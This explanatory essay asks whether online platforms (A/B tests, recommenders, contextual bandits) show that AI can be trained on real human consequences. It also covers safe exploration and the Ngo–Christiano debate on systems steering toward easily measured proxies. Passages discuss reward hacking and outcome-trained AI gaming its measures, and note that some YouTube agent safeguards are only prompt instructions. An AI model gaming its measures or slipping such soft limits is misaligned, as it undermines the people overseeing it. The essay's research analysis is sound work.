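# Online platforms that optimise directly on real human behaviour, and what they show about safety limits on AI training

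## The claim that safety keeps AI from learning on real consequences

Large online platforms run software that changes what people see, measures what they do next, and adjusts itself based on the result. A recommender system picks which videos, songs, posts or products each person sees from a catalogue too big to browse. An advertising system picks which advert fills a slot on a page, usually by predicting who will click or buy. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares what they do, so that it can keep the version that works better.

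In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, several researchers have argued that a system can learn from the real consequences of its actions only by trying things out on the world, that this is dangerous, and that developers will, or at least should, train their systems some other way. A feed that continually tests videos on real viewers looks like a counterexample. The obvious reply is that it proves little, because a bad guess by the feed bores one viewer for a few seconds, while a bad guess by a system running a power grid could do much more harm.

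### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score, and changes its behaviour to score higher next time. Suppose a video site has to choose between two clips to play after a cookery clip ends. It has played a second cookery clip 1,000 times, and 300 viewers watched it to the end. It has played a chess clip only 10 times, and 2 viewers finished it.

The site's *policy* is its rule for choosing which clip to play. "After cookery, always play more cookery" is a policy, and so is "play cookery nineteen times out of twenty and chess the other time". The *reward* is the number that training increases, which here is 1 when a viewer finishes the clip and 0 otherwise. Cookery is ahead so far, 30% to 20%, but ten plays is very little evidence, and the true rate for chess might well be 40%. A site that always plays the current favourite won't collect the data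 on chess needed to check.

Playing the chess clip anyway, to learn about it, is called *exploration*. If the true rate for chess is 20%, every 100 exploratory plays lose the site about 10 finished viewings and show some viewers a clip they don't care for. If the true rate is 40%, the same 100 plays gain about 10 finished viewings, and the site keeps gaining for as long as it uses the clip.

An *outcome* is something that happens in the world after the system acts, such as a viewer finishing a clip, closing the page or coming back the next day. A film critic's opinion of the system's choice is not an outcome. A site can seldom count exactly the outcome it cares about. It presumably wants viewers to be glad they stayed, but it can't measure that, so it counts finished clips. Finished clips are then a *proxy metric*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the site wants. This proxy is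 imprecise because people may finish a very short clip whether or not they enjoy it.

The last term is the *horizon*, the time between an action and the last consequence that counts towards its reward. In the example it is a few minutes. If the site rewarded its policy for viewers who still subscribe next year, the horizon would be a year, and each lesson would take that long to arrive. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on learning from stored data, give the standard formula for what training tries to make as large as possible:

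J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴr_H ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and H is the last step that counts. E is the average over all the ways events might go under that policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The formula doesn't limit H, so a designer can write down a horizon of ten years as easily as one of ten seconds, but the data is hard to get.

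### The claim in four premises

Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. To learn from outcomes, a system must sometimes try actions whose results are uncertain.
2. Some of those actions will do harm.
3. Harm in the real world is costly, and some of it nobody can undo.
4. Developers will therefore train their systems on simulations, on stored data or on human judgements instead.

The four steps come from several technical works, none of which contains all four without qualification. The first three are close to the text of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of research problems about accidents. One of those problems is *safe exploration*, which means learning by trial while keeping harmful actions rare or impossible. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try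 putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

Amodei and colleagues point out that bad exploration in an Atari game only loses the player some points, while a bad action in the real world can destroy the machine or trap it. Common exploration methods don't account for this. Some, such as the "nineteen times out of twenty" policy, occasionally choose an action at random, and others treat anything untried as promising. Cleverer methods, which follow one consistent plan of exploration for a long time, could do more damage, since a coherent bad plan may be more insidious than scattered random errors. Engineers can write a rule against each known catastrophe, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. That works when the catastrophes are few and the designers know them all, but Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could write the full list for a system running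 a power grid.

The remedies in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" resemble an early version of the fourth premise. A system could explore in simulation, learn from expert demonstrations, explore only where even its worst action is recoverable, or check risky actions with a human, though the human may face too many, too fast. But the paper concedes that it will "probably always be necessary to do some real-world exploration", because no simulator captures every complex situation. Its advice is about how much to explore and where, which is much weaker than predicting that developers won't explore in the real world. It also makes an exception for systems that only output a recommendation to a human, which it says typically have relatively limited potential for harm. Its example is speech systems, but a video feed also fits the description.

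*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles to turning laboratory methods into working products, and several of them are also premises of the claim that safety keeps AI from learning on real consequences. A real system has no separate training environment, so exploratory actions "do not come for free" and the system must behave acceptably the whole time it is learning. The paper expresses safety as a limit on the optimisation, which looks for the policy π that maximises total reward R(π) subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ Vₖ for every constraint k. Each Cₖ adds up one sort of harm, such as overheating or collisions, and Vₖ is the most of it that the operator will accept. In a looser version, the operator can see how much extra reward a small violation would bring and decide whether to allow it.

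Yet their paper also gives reason to doubt the fourth premise. They include recommender systems among their real-world systems, and they mention online advertising as a case where rewards can take months to arrive. They write that many such systems have no good simulator, so all the acting and exploring has to happen on the real system. Stored records help, but they seldom contain safety violations, so a system that learns from them sees few examples of what to avoid. A developer without a good simulator can't simply switch to a safer substitute, and may have to choose between exploring carefully on the real system and not using reinforcement learning at all.

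### What the substitutes can and cannot do

The tutorial by Levine and colleagues makes the fullest case for training on stored data. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the system trains on a set of records collected once, without interacting with the world, and only the finished policy goes into use. Their clearest example is medicine, where doctors would hesitate to treat a patient even with a fully trained policy, and using a half-trained one "would be out of the question". They also give the example of conversation, where trials with live humans might be prohibitively expensive at the scale that training needs. That concern is now outdated. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a language model in production whose developers used reinforcement learning on prompts sampled from live traffic, and switched to a different training method because it produced better engagement in A/B tests.

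No algorithm can make up for what stored data leave out. If the video site's records contain no plays of the chess clip, nothing in them can show that viewers would love it. Levine and colleagues treat exploration as outside the scope of offline methods. They also describe how mistakes compound. An early mistake takes a policy into situations the records don't cover, where it is more likely to make another. A theorem shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a policy copies a perfect expert and errs with probability ε in the kinds of situation its records cover. Over a task of H steps, the best guarantee on its expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If the policy can instead act during training and receive the right answer for each situation it reaches, the guarantee grows only with Hε. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10 mistakes when it learns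 only from records and 0.1 when it can act, ignoring constant factors.

These are worst-case guarantees, and average performance may be much better. But they suggest that the pressure for live experience will be greatest on long tasks. Live experience also comes slowest on those tasks.

Human judgement is the other substitute for real consequences. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes a method that collects this judgement before the system acts, so that the system doesn't have to learn by experience what happens when, for example, it sends an embarrassing email to someone's boss. A model of the environment generates imaginary behaviour, a person scores it, and a neural network learns to predict the scores. The method selects behaviours for which the predictor's scores are uncertain, as well as behaviours that are new or look very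 bad. It also selects some that look suspiciously good, to catch *reward hacking*, which is raising the reward in a way the designers did not want. The system acts only once the person is satisfied with the predictor.

In a simple navigation game, the resulting agent avoided a trap completely, while systems that learned only from places they had visited never discovered it. The users in these experiments were simulated, though, and the worlds were simple. The method also needs a working model of how the environment responds, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues find missing in many real systems. It is hard to see how anyone would build a model of ten million viewers accurate enough to replace testing videos on them.

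### Why it matters for AI risk

If safety does keep AI from learning on real consequences, that limit also gives some protection that nobody had to design. Systems that never train on real consequences are never selected for producing them, so they have less opportunity to learn to pursue a measured result by whatever means work. The AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano debated something close to this in the comments on Ngo's post *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*. Christiano had warned of a future steered by automated systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes rather than fewer crimes.

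Ngo answered that such training would be very hard because the tasks have long feedback loops, which make trial and error slow. Developers would more likely teach general reasoning on tasks with quick feedback and then transfer it to the slow ones. Ngo thought a system that understood the world well enough to do that would have no particular reason to focus on the easily measured version of a goal.

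Christiano gave two reasons for doubt. The first was that training on short horizons may produce long-range aims anyway. If a system's training already covers tasks from one second to one month, it has crossed about six orders of magnitude, and going from a month to two years is only one more. The second was that commercial pressure will push developers towards longer horizons, because the valuable tasks involve preparing for the future and gaining flexible influence. Collecting ten thousand historical examples of one-year plans seemed to Christiano "quite realistic". Christiano put the odds that consequences over usefully long horizons would be too expensive to train on at close to even.

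Much of the disagreement was about the gap between two uses of measurement that Ngo distinguished. Some measurements are cheap enough to repeat many times as a training signal. Others are affordable only as a check on whether a deployed system is doing a good job, and another commenter guessed that these might cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. Ngo expected a wide gap and found it reassuring, because a system can't have learned to game a check that it never trained on. Christiano expected a narrower gap, since developers design the training signal so that systems will do well on the later check. By the end, Ngo allowed that long-horizon real-world data might plausibly play a significant part in training, but doubted there would be enough of it to change motives that a system had already acquired.

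Ngo classed Facebook's newsfeed as steering the future in a weak sense, towards political polarisation. Christiano disagreed, arguing that the feed steers the world towards polarisation about as much as a toaster steers it towards toast, because nobody selects the feed's actions for that long-run effect. He considered A/B testing "much closer to future-steering". If the tests covered effects across more users and over longer periods, the selection would push the world towards whatever the company measures. Both accepted that steering the very long term would also require the system itself to generalise further.

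Ngo's obstacle differs slightly from the one in the four premises. Ngo worries that real consequences arrive too slowly to train on, while Amodei and colleagues worry that they may be disastrous. A task can have one problem without the other. A ten-year forecast takes a decade to check but harms nobody in the meantime, whereas a robot helicopter crash does damage but provides feedback within a second. A platform has to overcome both obstacles before we can learn much from it about powerful AI.

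Ought, an organisation building an AI research assistant, conceded part of this claim early. Its 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* places systems on a spectrum between two types. A *process-based* system works in steps that people can understand, each supervised directly, while an *outcome-based* system is supervised only on its final results. An outcome-based adviser on business decisions, for example, trains on the returns from past trades, launches and hires, and learns to favour whatever looks good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates choices that a well-equipped human supervisor approves in advance.

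Ought's essay describes gathering outcome data for long-range forecasting, policy and planning as "somewhere between expensive and impossible". It then lists tasks where the data are much easier to get, starting with keeping people engaged with videos and posts. Ought worries that AI could become very good at persuading and engaging people while lagging at the slow tasks that call for wisdom, and that capable outcome-based systems could eventually learn to game their measures.

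### Two readings, and what would count against them

In its universal form, the claim is that safety prevents every developer from training any system on real consequences. In its restricted form, it is that developers will not train powerful, general-purpose agents this way, whatever they do with video feeds. One real counterexample refutes the universal form. The restricted form is harder to refute, and recent events give it some support. In October 2026 OpenAI stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the models now work with a stored version of the web, and *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the decision followed a series of incidents. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety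 cases for frontier AI training* had called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

Here a leading laboratory is doing what the fourth premise predicts. But while cutting a model off from the live web stops it from learning by its own actions there, it doesn't by itself stop a company from training on what millions of users do after the model answers them. The fourth premise also predicts that developers will hold back, and danger alone doesn't always make them do so, even when physical harm is possible. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) notes that self-driving car companies advertised their use of data from cars already on the road to tune their algorithms. It also discusses two accidents in which US investigators named a lack of adequate safety measures as the probable cause.

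What platforms can show about the restricted reading depends on why they can use live trial and error. Their mistakes may do little harm, which would make the third premise false for them. Their feedback may be fast enough to avoid Ngo's obstacle. Their range of actions may also be limited, which would make them a case of what Amodei and colleagues call bounded exploration, because the worst a recommender can do in one move is show somebody the worst item in its catalogue. Each explanation may be less true of platforms than it looks, and each may or may not carry over to an agent that writes code or sends emails.

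To count against the claim, a platform must learn from real consequences, and four tests determine whether it does. The first is that the system must act on real people. Game-playing programs and systems trained wholly in simulation fail this test.

The second is that training uses measured consequences. A chatbot that learns from paid raters' scores doesn't meet this condition, even though the raters are real people, because a score is a judgement of the answer, not a record of what happened because of it. A user's thumbs-up is harder to classify because it is both an action and an opinion.

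The third test is whether the system adjusts automatically, meaning the measured result changes it without a person weighing each change. A shopkeeper who rearranges the window after reading the week's sales also learns from outcomes, but this isn't AI training. A/B tests are a borderline case when a manager reads the result and decides what to launch.

The fourth is a live loop, in which the adjusted system goes back to users and what they do next feeds the next adjustment. A policy trained once on old purchase records fails this test, even though the purchases were real. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the ordinary language model as a "static artifact" that gains nothing from its encounters with users once it is deployed, so it fails too. A slow loop still passes, even if each round takes a month. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues set out a routine that would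 qualify, in which a policy runs for a while, its records are used to train a successor, and the successor then runs and produces new records.

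## A/B tests: choosing product changes by their measured effect on users

An A/B test is the simplest way for a platform to learn from what its users do, and people still propose the changes, analyse the results and decide what to launch. Suppose an online shop has 100 million visitors a day, 5% of whom buy something, and a designer thinks a shorter checkout page would raise that share. The shop's software randomly assigns each visitor to a *control* group, which gets the old page, or a *treatment* group, which gets the new one. Returning visitors get the same version again. The software records who buys, and after a week or two an analyst compares the groups. If a larger share of the treatment group bought something, by a margin that chance alone would seldom produce, a manager will probably launch the new page for everyone.

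Random assignment matters because users who differ in one way tend to differ in others. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's (2020) textbook on online experiments, gives an example from Microsoft's Office 365. Subscribers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel. This is because heavy users run into more errors and are also less likely to leave, not because crashes make people stay. Random assignment spreads heavy users evenly over both groups, so they don't bias the comparison.

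Before the test starts, the team has to choose the main metric, the number that decides whether the change worked. Kohavi, Tang and Xu want a metric that the team can measure within a week or two and that predicts progress towards the company's long-term goals. They reject profit, since a price rise can lift profit for a while and lose customers later. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, weighs advertising revenue against measures such as how often each user comes back, because maximising revenue alone would mean filling the page with adverts. The main metric is therefore a proxy metric, and it doesn't capture most of what happens after the test ends.

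### How many users a test needs

Even two identical pages won't sell exactly the same amount, so the shop needs enough visitors for a real difference to stand out from chance. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, derive a simple rule for the size of each group:

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here n is the number of users in each group, σ² is the variance of the metric (how much it varies between users), and δ is the smallest change the test should be able to detect.

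The 16 comes from two requirements. First, a page with no effect should produce a "statistically significant" difference only 5% of the time, so the threshold for significance is 1.96 standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone produces. Second, a real change of size δ should produce a statistically significant difference 80% of the time, so δ must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.8 standard errors in total. The standard error is σ√(2/n), so setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives 15.68σ²/δ², where 15.68 is rounded up to 16.

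For a yes-or-no metric such as buying, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share who buy, so the shop's variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If the shop wants to detect a 1% relative change, from 5% of visitors buying to 5.05%, δ is 0.0005 and each group needs 16 × 0.0475 / 0.0005², or about 3 million users. A 10% relative change would need about 30,000 in each group, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

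A test with too few visitors can produce a wildly misleading result. Kohavi and two colleagues discuss a published test in which one landing page persuaded 3 of 82 visitors and another persuaded 12 of 75, which the publisher reported as a gain of 337%. By their rule, the test needed about 41,600 visitors per page to detect a 10% change. The three had worked on tens of thousands of tests between them at Airbnb, Booking, Amazon and Microsoft, and had never seen a gain close to that size.

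A/B tests need many subjects, which also limits where they can be used. A large online shop can get 6 million visitors in an afternoon, but a power company does not have millions of grids to split into two groups.

### Limiting the damage from a bad variant

Suppose the new checkout page is worse and cuts purchases by 2%. The shop normally makes 5 million sales a day. If it shows the page to 1% of its visitors, those million people make 49,000 purchases instead of 50,000. The *exploration cost* is what an exploratory action loses, and for whom, when it turns out worse than the best action known. Here, the shop loses 1,000 sales a day, or 0.02% of the total. If it had launched the page to everyone without a test, it would have lost 100,000 sales a day and might well have attributed the drop to something else, such as the weather.

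The shop can also detect the harm quickly. Under the sample-size rule, detecting a 2% cut in purchases takes 760,000 users per group, so one day with a million in each is in principle enough. Detecting a 0.2% cut takes 76 million users per group, more than the shop would have even if it split a whole day's visitors evenly between the two groups. If the shop misses this smaller harm and launches the page, it loses 10,000 sales a day for as long as the page stays up, ten times the daily loss from testing the page with the 2% cut.

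Companies usually start a test with a small share of users and widen it in steps. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021) divides the rollout into two stages. The steps before 50% of users are meant to limit risk and catch problems early. The step at 50% is for measuring the effect, because two equal groups give the most accurate comparison.

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) gives an algorithm that expands a rollout as quickly as a risk limit allows. The operator picks a loss C, such as the trips of 1,000 users, and a small probability R. Before each stage, the algorithm sets the size of the next treatment group so that, given the data so far, the chance of losing more than C is at most R. It stops expanding the group at 50% of users, and it can also cut the group to zero, which returns everyone to the old version. *Balancing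 Risk and Reward* (2023) instead sets a risk budget for the whole experiment and sizes each stage so that the total effect on treated users stays above a chosen floor with high probability.

Both methods are working examples of safe exploration. Each keeps a harm (lost orders) within a limit (the operator's budget), which is the same form of constraint that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wrote for reinforcement learning.

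A page can also improve its main metric and do harm elsewhere. Companies therefore watch *guardrail metrics*, such as crash rates, which a change must not worsen. A small test can easily miss a real worsening, so the lack of a significant one isn't enough to show that a change is safe. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) describes two checks for each guardrail. A *non-inferiority test* requires evidence that the metric hasn't worsened by more than an agreed margin, and an *inferiority test* checks for evidence that it has worsened at all. A change can pass the first and fail the second when a large A/B test clearly shows that the metric worsened, but by less than the margin. Running both gives some protection if a team has set its margin too generously.

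*Better Experiments with LLM Evals* (Spotify, 2026) reports that the company's teams roll back about 42% of the experiments they launch, to prevent damage to secondary "guardrail" metrics such as session length, crash rates and retention (whether users come back). No earlier evaluation had flagged those problems. This is good evidence that live tests catch harms that other checks miss, but they can only catch harms that someone has chosen to measure. For example, a count of purchases would not have detected the distress that critics feared from Facebook's experiment on the emotional tone of users' feeds.

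### How often ideas fail

In 2012 an employee working on Bing suggested lengthening the headlines of adverts by adding the first line of text to the title. The idea attracted little interest and waited more than six months until a developer noticed how easy it would be to code. Within hours of the test's start, an automatic alert flagged unusually high revenue from the new layout. Such alerts usually indicate a bug, such as billing advertisers twice, but this increase was real. Revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the measures of user experience didn't get significantly worse. Kohavi, Tang and Xu call it the best revenue-generating idea in Bing's history.

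Results like that are rare. Bing runs over 10,000 experiments a year but finds a simple change with so large an effect only once every few years. Most ideas don't improve the main metric. Kohavi and colleagues collect estimates of the share that really do: 33% at Microsoft as a whole, 15% at Bing, about 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% in Airbnb's search. These figures are rough, since the companies may count differently.

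More recent win rates are similar. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* (2025) reports that about 12% of tests produce a winner in the two divisions that run most of the company's experiments. About 64% are useful by the paper's standard, which means they give a clear answer of any kind, including that a change makes things worse. Spotify's *Win rate* reports that over 300 teams run more than 10,000 experiments a year, so a 12% win rate would mean roughly 1,200 improvements a year.

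Some of those improvements will be flukes. If 100 of 1,000 tested changes are real improvements, tests with the usual settings will detect 80 of them. The other 900 changes do nothing, but 2.5% of them, about 22, will look like significant gains by chance. That makes about 102 apparent winners, of which 22% are false. On the same assumptions, about 200 of Spotify's 1,200 would be false. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* reports a similar figure from 2,766 real experiments on a commercial testing platform. At the 5% significance level, between 18% and 25% of the significant results came from changes that had no effect, mainly because about 70% of all the changes tested had none.

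Bing's relevance team, which has several hundred people, is responsible for raising one metric by 2% a year. The team calculates the total by adding up the effects of every change it launches. Because it tries thousands of variants and some win by luck, it tests each winner again and counts only the second result towards the 2%.

### Whether this is optimisation

A designer thought of the checkout page, an analyst read the numbers and a manager approved the launch. No program adjusted itself, so it may seem a stretch to call any of this optimisation in the machine-learning sense.

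Repeated A/B tests can improve a product without anyone knowing why the successful changes work, much as a plant breeder can produce a sweeter apple by growing many seedlings and keeping the best, without knowing which genes make it sweet. Suppose an online shop's staff come up with 200 changes in a year. Twenty would each raise purchases by 0.5%, 40 would each lower them by 0.5%, and 140 would have no effect. Harmful changes probably outnumber helpful ones on a mature product. Spotify finds that its results skew negative, since a single bug is enough to make things worse. If the shop launched all 200 changes, purchases would fall by about 10%. If it tests each change on 12 million visitors per group and launches only those that show a statistically significant increase in purchases, it keeps about 16 of the good ones and almost none of the bad, and purchases rise by about 8%. The staff's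 ideas are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from using visitors' behaviour to choose among them.

A/B tests sometimes leave designers and managers with less influence over a product than their roles suggest. Google once tested 41 shades of blue on its search results pages, leaving little to its designers' judgement. At Amazon, as Kohavi, Tang and Xu recount, Greg Linden built a prototype that recommended products based on what was in the shopping cart. A senior vice-president objected that it would distract customers from paying, and Linden was ordered to stop. He tested it anyway. The feature won by so much that Amazon was losing a noticeable amount of money without it, and the company launched it despite the vice-president's objection.

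Choosing changes this way is slow, though. Evaluating one change can take up to millions of users and a week or more, whereas an ordinary learning algorithm adjusts itself after every small batch of data. Even Spotify runs short of users. Its teams ran 520 experiments on the mobile home screen alone in one year and still struggled to test all their ideas. A/B testing also mostly finds improvements close to the existing product. Kohavi, Tang and Xu compare it to climbing a hill by small steps, which leads to the top of the nearest hill but not necessarily the highest one. They recommend trying a few radical changes as well, and say that most of those fail. Small gains can still add up, and they produced most of the 15% to 25% annual growth in Bing's advertising revenue.

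Ordinary A/B testing meets three of the four tests for a counterexample. It acts on real people, it selects changes based on what they did, and it runs as a live loop, since each winner becomes the control for the next test. It falls short on the fourth test, automatic adjustment, because a person weighs each change. How far short depends on how much that person's judgement adds. Spotify's rule is to ship a change if a key metric improves and nothing gets worse, and to abort if metrics fall. A manager who always follows that rule adds little that a program couldn't.

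Han, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Statistical Feedback*, proposed using A/B test results as training data. The winning version in each test would count as the preferred one. A *reward model* would learn to predict these preferences, and a generative model would be trained to score well on the reward model. The researchers tried this only in numerical experiments.

Several companies have since automated a different part of the process, the engineers' work of devising changes. Most still require people to approve changes. In *AutoLR* (2026), AI agents find ideas, write the code and run the offline evaluations, but engineers choose which candidates go to a live test and human reviewers decide on each full launch. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. The agents' changes raised search volume by 0.23% in a live test, and several were designs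 that the human team had never tried.

*AgentX* (2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that uses live A/B test results as its reward. In three weeks, the system turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes and raised the time people spent in the app by 0.56%. A guardrail can block a change regardless of its gains, and people still review some decisions. The system also rewrites its agents' instructions based on past runs, so the process that generates ideas is also subject to selection.

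YouTube has gone furthest in handing over the choice of what to test. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe two agents built on Google's Gemini models. One proposes changes to the model that ranks videos, including changes to the reward that the ranking model trains on, and scores them on stored data. The other runs once a day, ranks the candidates, promotes the best to live experiments and ends the weak ones. The paper writes the whole task as an optimisation:

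Φ* = arg max M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

Φ is the design of the ranking system, θ*(Φ) is the model trained under that design, and M is the live metric that YouTube ultimately cares about. G covers limits such as training cost. Human researchers have traditionally done this job, and the formula would describe their work equally well.

Several of the agents' changes have launched on YouTube. Some of the safeguards are plain instructions in the second agent's prompt, such as one not to let a certain metric rise by more than 1%. On its own, such an instruction is weaker protection than a veto in code. Both agents read a shared journal of past experiments, including any live results, before they choose what to try next. At least this part of the loop is therefore automatic, and viewers' behaviour in one round of tests changes what YouTube tries on them in the next without an engineer having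 to pick the experiment.

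## Contextual bandits in advertising and news: learning from each impression

An A/B test can take a week and millions of users to answer one question, and everyone then gets the same version. That is too slow for a news site whose stories may be stale by the evening, and it doesn't suit a site whose readers want different things. Such sites, and advertisers with the same problem, often use a *contextual bandit*, a program that takes in a description of the visitor, picks one item to show, records whether the visitor clicks, and uses the result to improve its later choices. Each showing of an item to a person is an *impression*, and the program can learn from every one. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts learns about a machine only by playing it.

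### One choice, one reward

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, set out the procedure for Yahoo!'s front page. In each round t, the program:

1. observes the context xₜ, a list of numbers describing the visitor and the available items;
2. picks one action aₜ from those available, such as a story to feature;
3. observes the reward rₜ of that action, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click, and updates its policy.

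The program gets no data on what the visitor would have done with any other story. Training an image classifier is easier in this respect. If the classifier labels a cat as a dog, the correct label shows how good every possible answer would have been. A bandit has no such label, so it has to explore.

*Regret* measures how much reward the program misses by not knowing the best action from the start:

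R(T) = E[ Σₜ r(t, aₜ*) ] − E[ Σₜ r(t, aₜ) ]

Both sums run over T rounds. The action with the highest expected reward in round t is aₜ*, and aₜ is the action the program took. If perfect choices would bring 20,000 clicks and the program gets 19,900, its regret is 100 clicks. Some regret is unavoidable, so researchers study how fast it grows. If it grows more slowly than T, the average regret per impression shrinks towards zero.

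An A/B test usually keeps each group's share of visitors fixed until it ends. A bandit changes the shares as results arrive, and it can settle on different items for different kinds of visitor. Nobody approves each change, so a bandit running on a live site meets the criterion of automatic adjustment, which ordinary A/B testing does not.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes full reinforcement learning as a sequence of contextual bandits in which each context depends on the earlier actions. A bandit ignores that dependence and treats each impression separately, so only the first reward, r₀, counts in the formula for J(π). A bandit that shows a misleading advert is rewarded for the click and is not penalised if the visitor stays away next week.

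Real visitors are affected by what they saw on earlier visits. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports a 66-day experiment with over five million users of an Android app store. Some users always saw one advert above their search results, and others always saw between two and six. Six adverts brought in 43% more revenue per user than one. But showing more adverts cut installs by up to 5% and daily engagement by up to 2.2%, and users searched up to 3% more, perhaps because they had trouble finding the app they wanted. A bandit rewarded for immediate revenue would not detect the lost engagement.

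### Three rules for exploring

The simplest rule is *ε-greedy*. With probability ε (epsilon), the program picks an item at random, and otherwise it picks the item with the best record so far. With only two clips, an ε of 10% gives the "nineteen times out of twenty" policy, because half of the random picks land on the favourite. The rule is easy to run, but its random picks ignore past results, so a clip that a million viewers have rejected gets as many random plays as one that nobody has tried.

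*Upper confidence bound* rules direct exploration towards items with little data. The program scores each item by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its average reward so far, then picks the item with the highest score. In the version without context that Li and colleagues tested, the bonus is α/√n, where n is the number of times the program has shown the item and α sets how much it explores. In the earlier example of the video site's two clips, suppose α is 1. For cookery, 300 of 1,000 viewers finished, so it scores 0.30 + 0.03 = 0.33. For chess, 2 of 10 finished, so it scores 0.20 + 0.32 = 0.52, and the site plays chess. If viewers go on finishing chess 20% of the time, the chess clip's score drops below cookery's after about 58 plays in total.

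*LinUCB*, the algorithm that Li and colleagues introduced, adds the context:

aₜ = arg maxₐ ( θ̂ₐᵀx + α √( xᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ x ) )

The first term, the predicted click rate, multiplies the numbers in the context x by a list of weights θ̂ₐ. The program fits these weights to past clicks on story a using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small. The second term is the bonus. The matrix Aₐ equals DₐᵀDₐ + I, where each row of Dₐ is the context of one earlier visitor who saw the story and I is the identity matrix. The square root gets smaller as more visitors similar to the current one see the story. If the site has shown a story to thousands of pensioners and hardly any teenagers, the story gets a larger bonus for the next teenager than for the next pensioner. If every context is the number 1, the bonus reduces to α/√(n + 1), which is almost the same as the bonus in the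 rule without context.

*Thompson sampling* explores at random, and explores more when its estimates are less certain. The program keeps a probability distribution for each item's click rate, draws one value from each, and shows the item with the highest draw. Each item's chance of being shown therefore equals the probability, given the data, that it is the best. Suppose the video site begins by treating all finishing rates as equally likely. For chess, 2 finishes and 8 failures give the distribution Beta(3, 9), which is wide, with an average of 25%. For cookery, the distribution is Beta(301, 701), which is narrow, with an average of about 30%. Chess gets the higher draw about 31% of the time. After another thousand plays of chess videos at a 20% finishing rate, chess would almost never get the higher draw.

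### The price of exploring

A hypothetical advertising system serves a million impressions. Visitors click on its best advert 2% of the time, and the system gives 2% of impressions, or 20,000, to alternatives that average 1.5%. Those 20,000 impressions bring 300 clicks, where the best advert would have brought 400. Exploration therefore loses 100 clicks, or 0.5% of the 20,000 that the best advert would have brought across all million impressions. If one of the alternatives has a click rate of 2.2%, switching to it brings about 2,000 extra clicks in the next million impressions, twenty times the number lost to exploration.

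If exploration stays at 2%, the system keeps losing 100 clicks per million impressions. With a fixed set of adverts it should explore less over time, but news and adverts keep changing. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, trained a policy on one day of data from MSN, Microsoft's news portal, then stopped updating it. On the second day it got 73% of the click rate of a policy trained on that day's data, and on the third day 46%.

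A better exploration rule loses fewer clicks. Chapelle and Li (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, compared several rules using real visitor records and real adverts, with simulated clicks. About 13,000 visits arrived each hour, and for each one the rule chose from an average of 1,364 eligible adverts. Regret over four days was 3.72% for the best version of Thompson sampling, 4.14% for LinUCB, 4.98% for ε-greedy and 31.95% for random choice. A rule that never explored on purpose had a regret of 5.00%, almost the same as ε-greedy. Chapelle and Li suggest that the changing mix of visitors produced some exploration by itself. Deliberate exploration may therefore help less than the theory implies when contexts vary a lot.

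Slow feedback increases regret. In a separate simulation with ten items, Chapelle and Li delivered the results in batches. When the wait grew from one step to 1,000, the regret of the upper confidence bound rule rose from about 24,000 to 226,000, and that of Thompson sampling from about 9,000 to 59,000. The upper confidence bound rule does badly because it is deterministic and repeats the same poor choice until new data arrive, while Thompson sampling spreads its choices. Both results are relevant to Ngo's obstacle, since even these simple learners get much worse when consequences arrive late.

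*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) simulated tests of marketing messages using open rates from a field test. It found that Thompson sampling, a bandit method, mainly reduced the losses from testing weak messages. The method did little to improve the final choice of message compared with an even split of the traffic.

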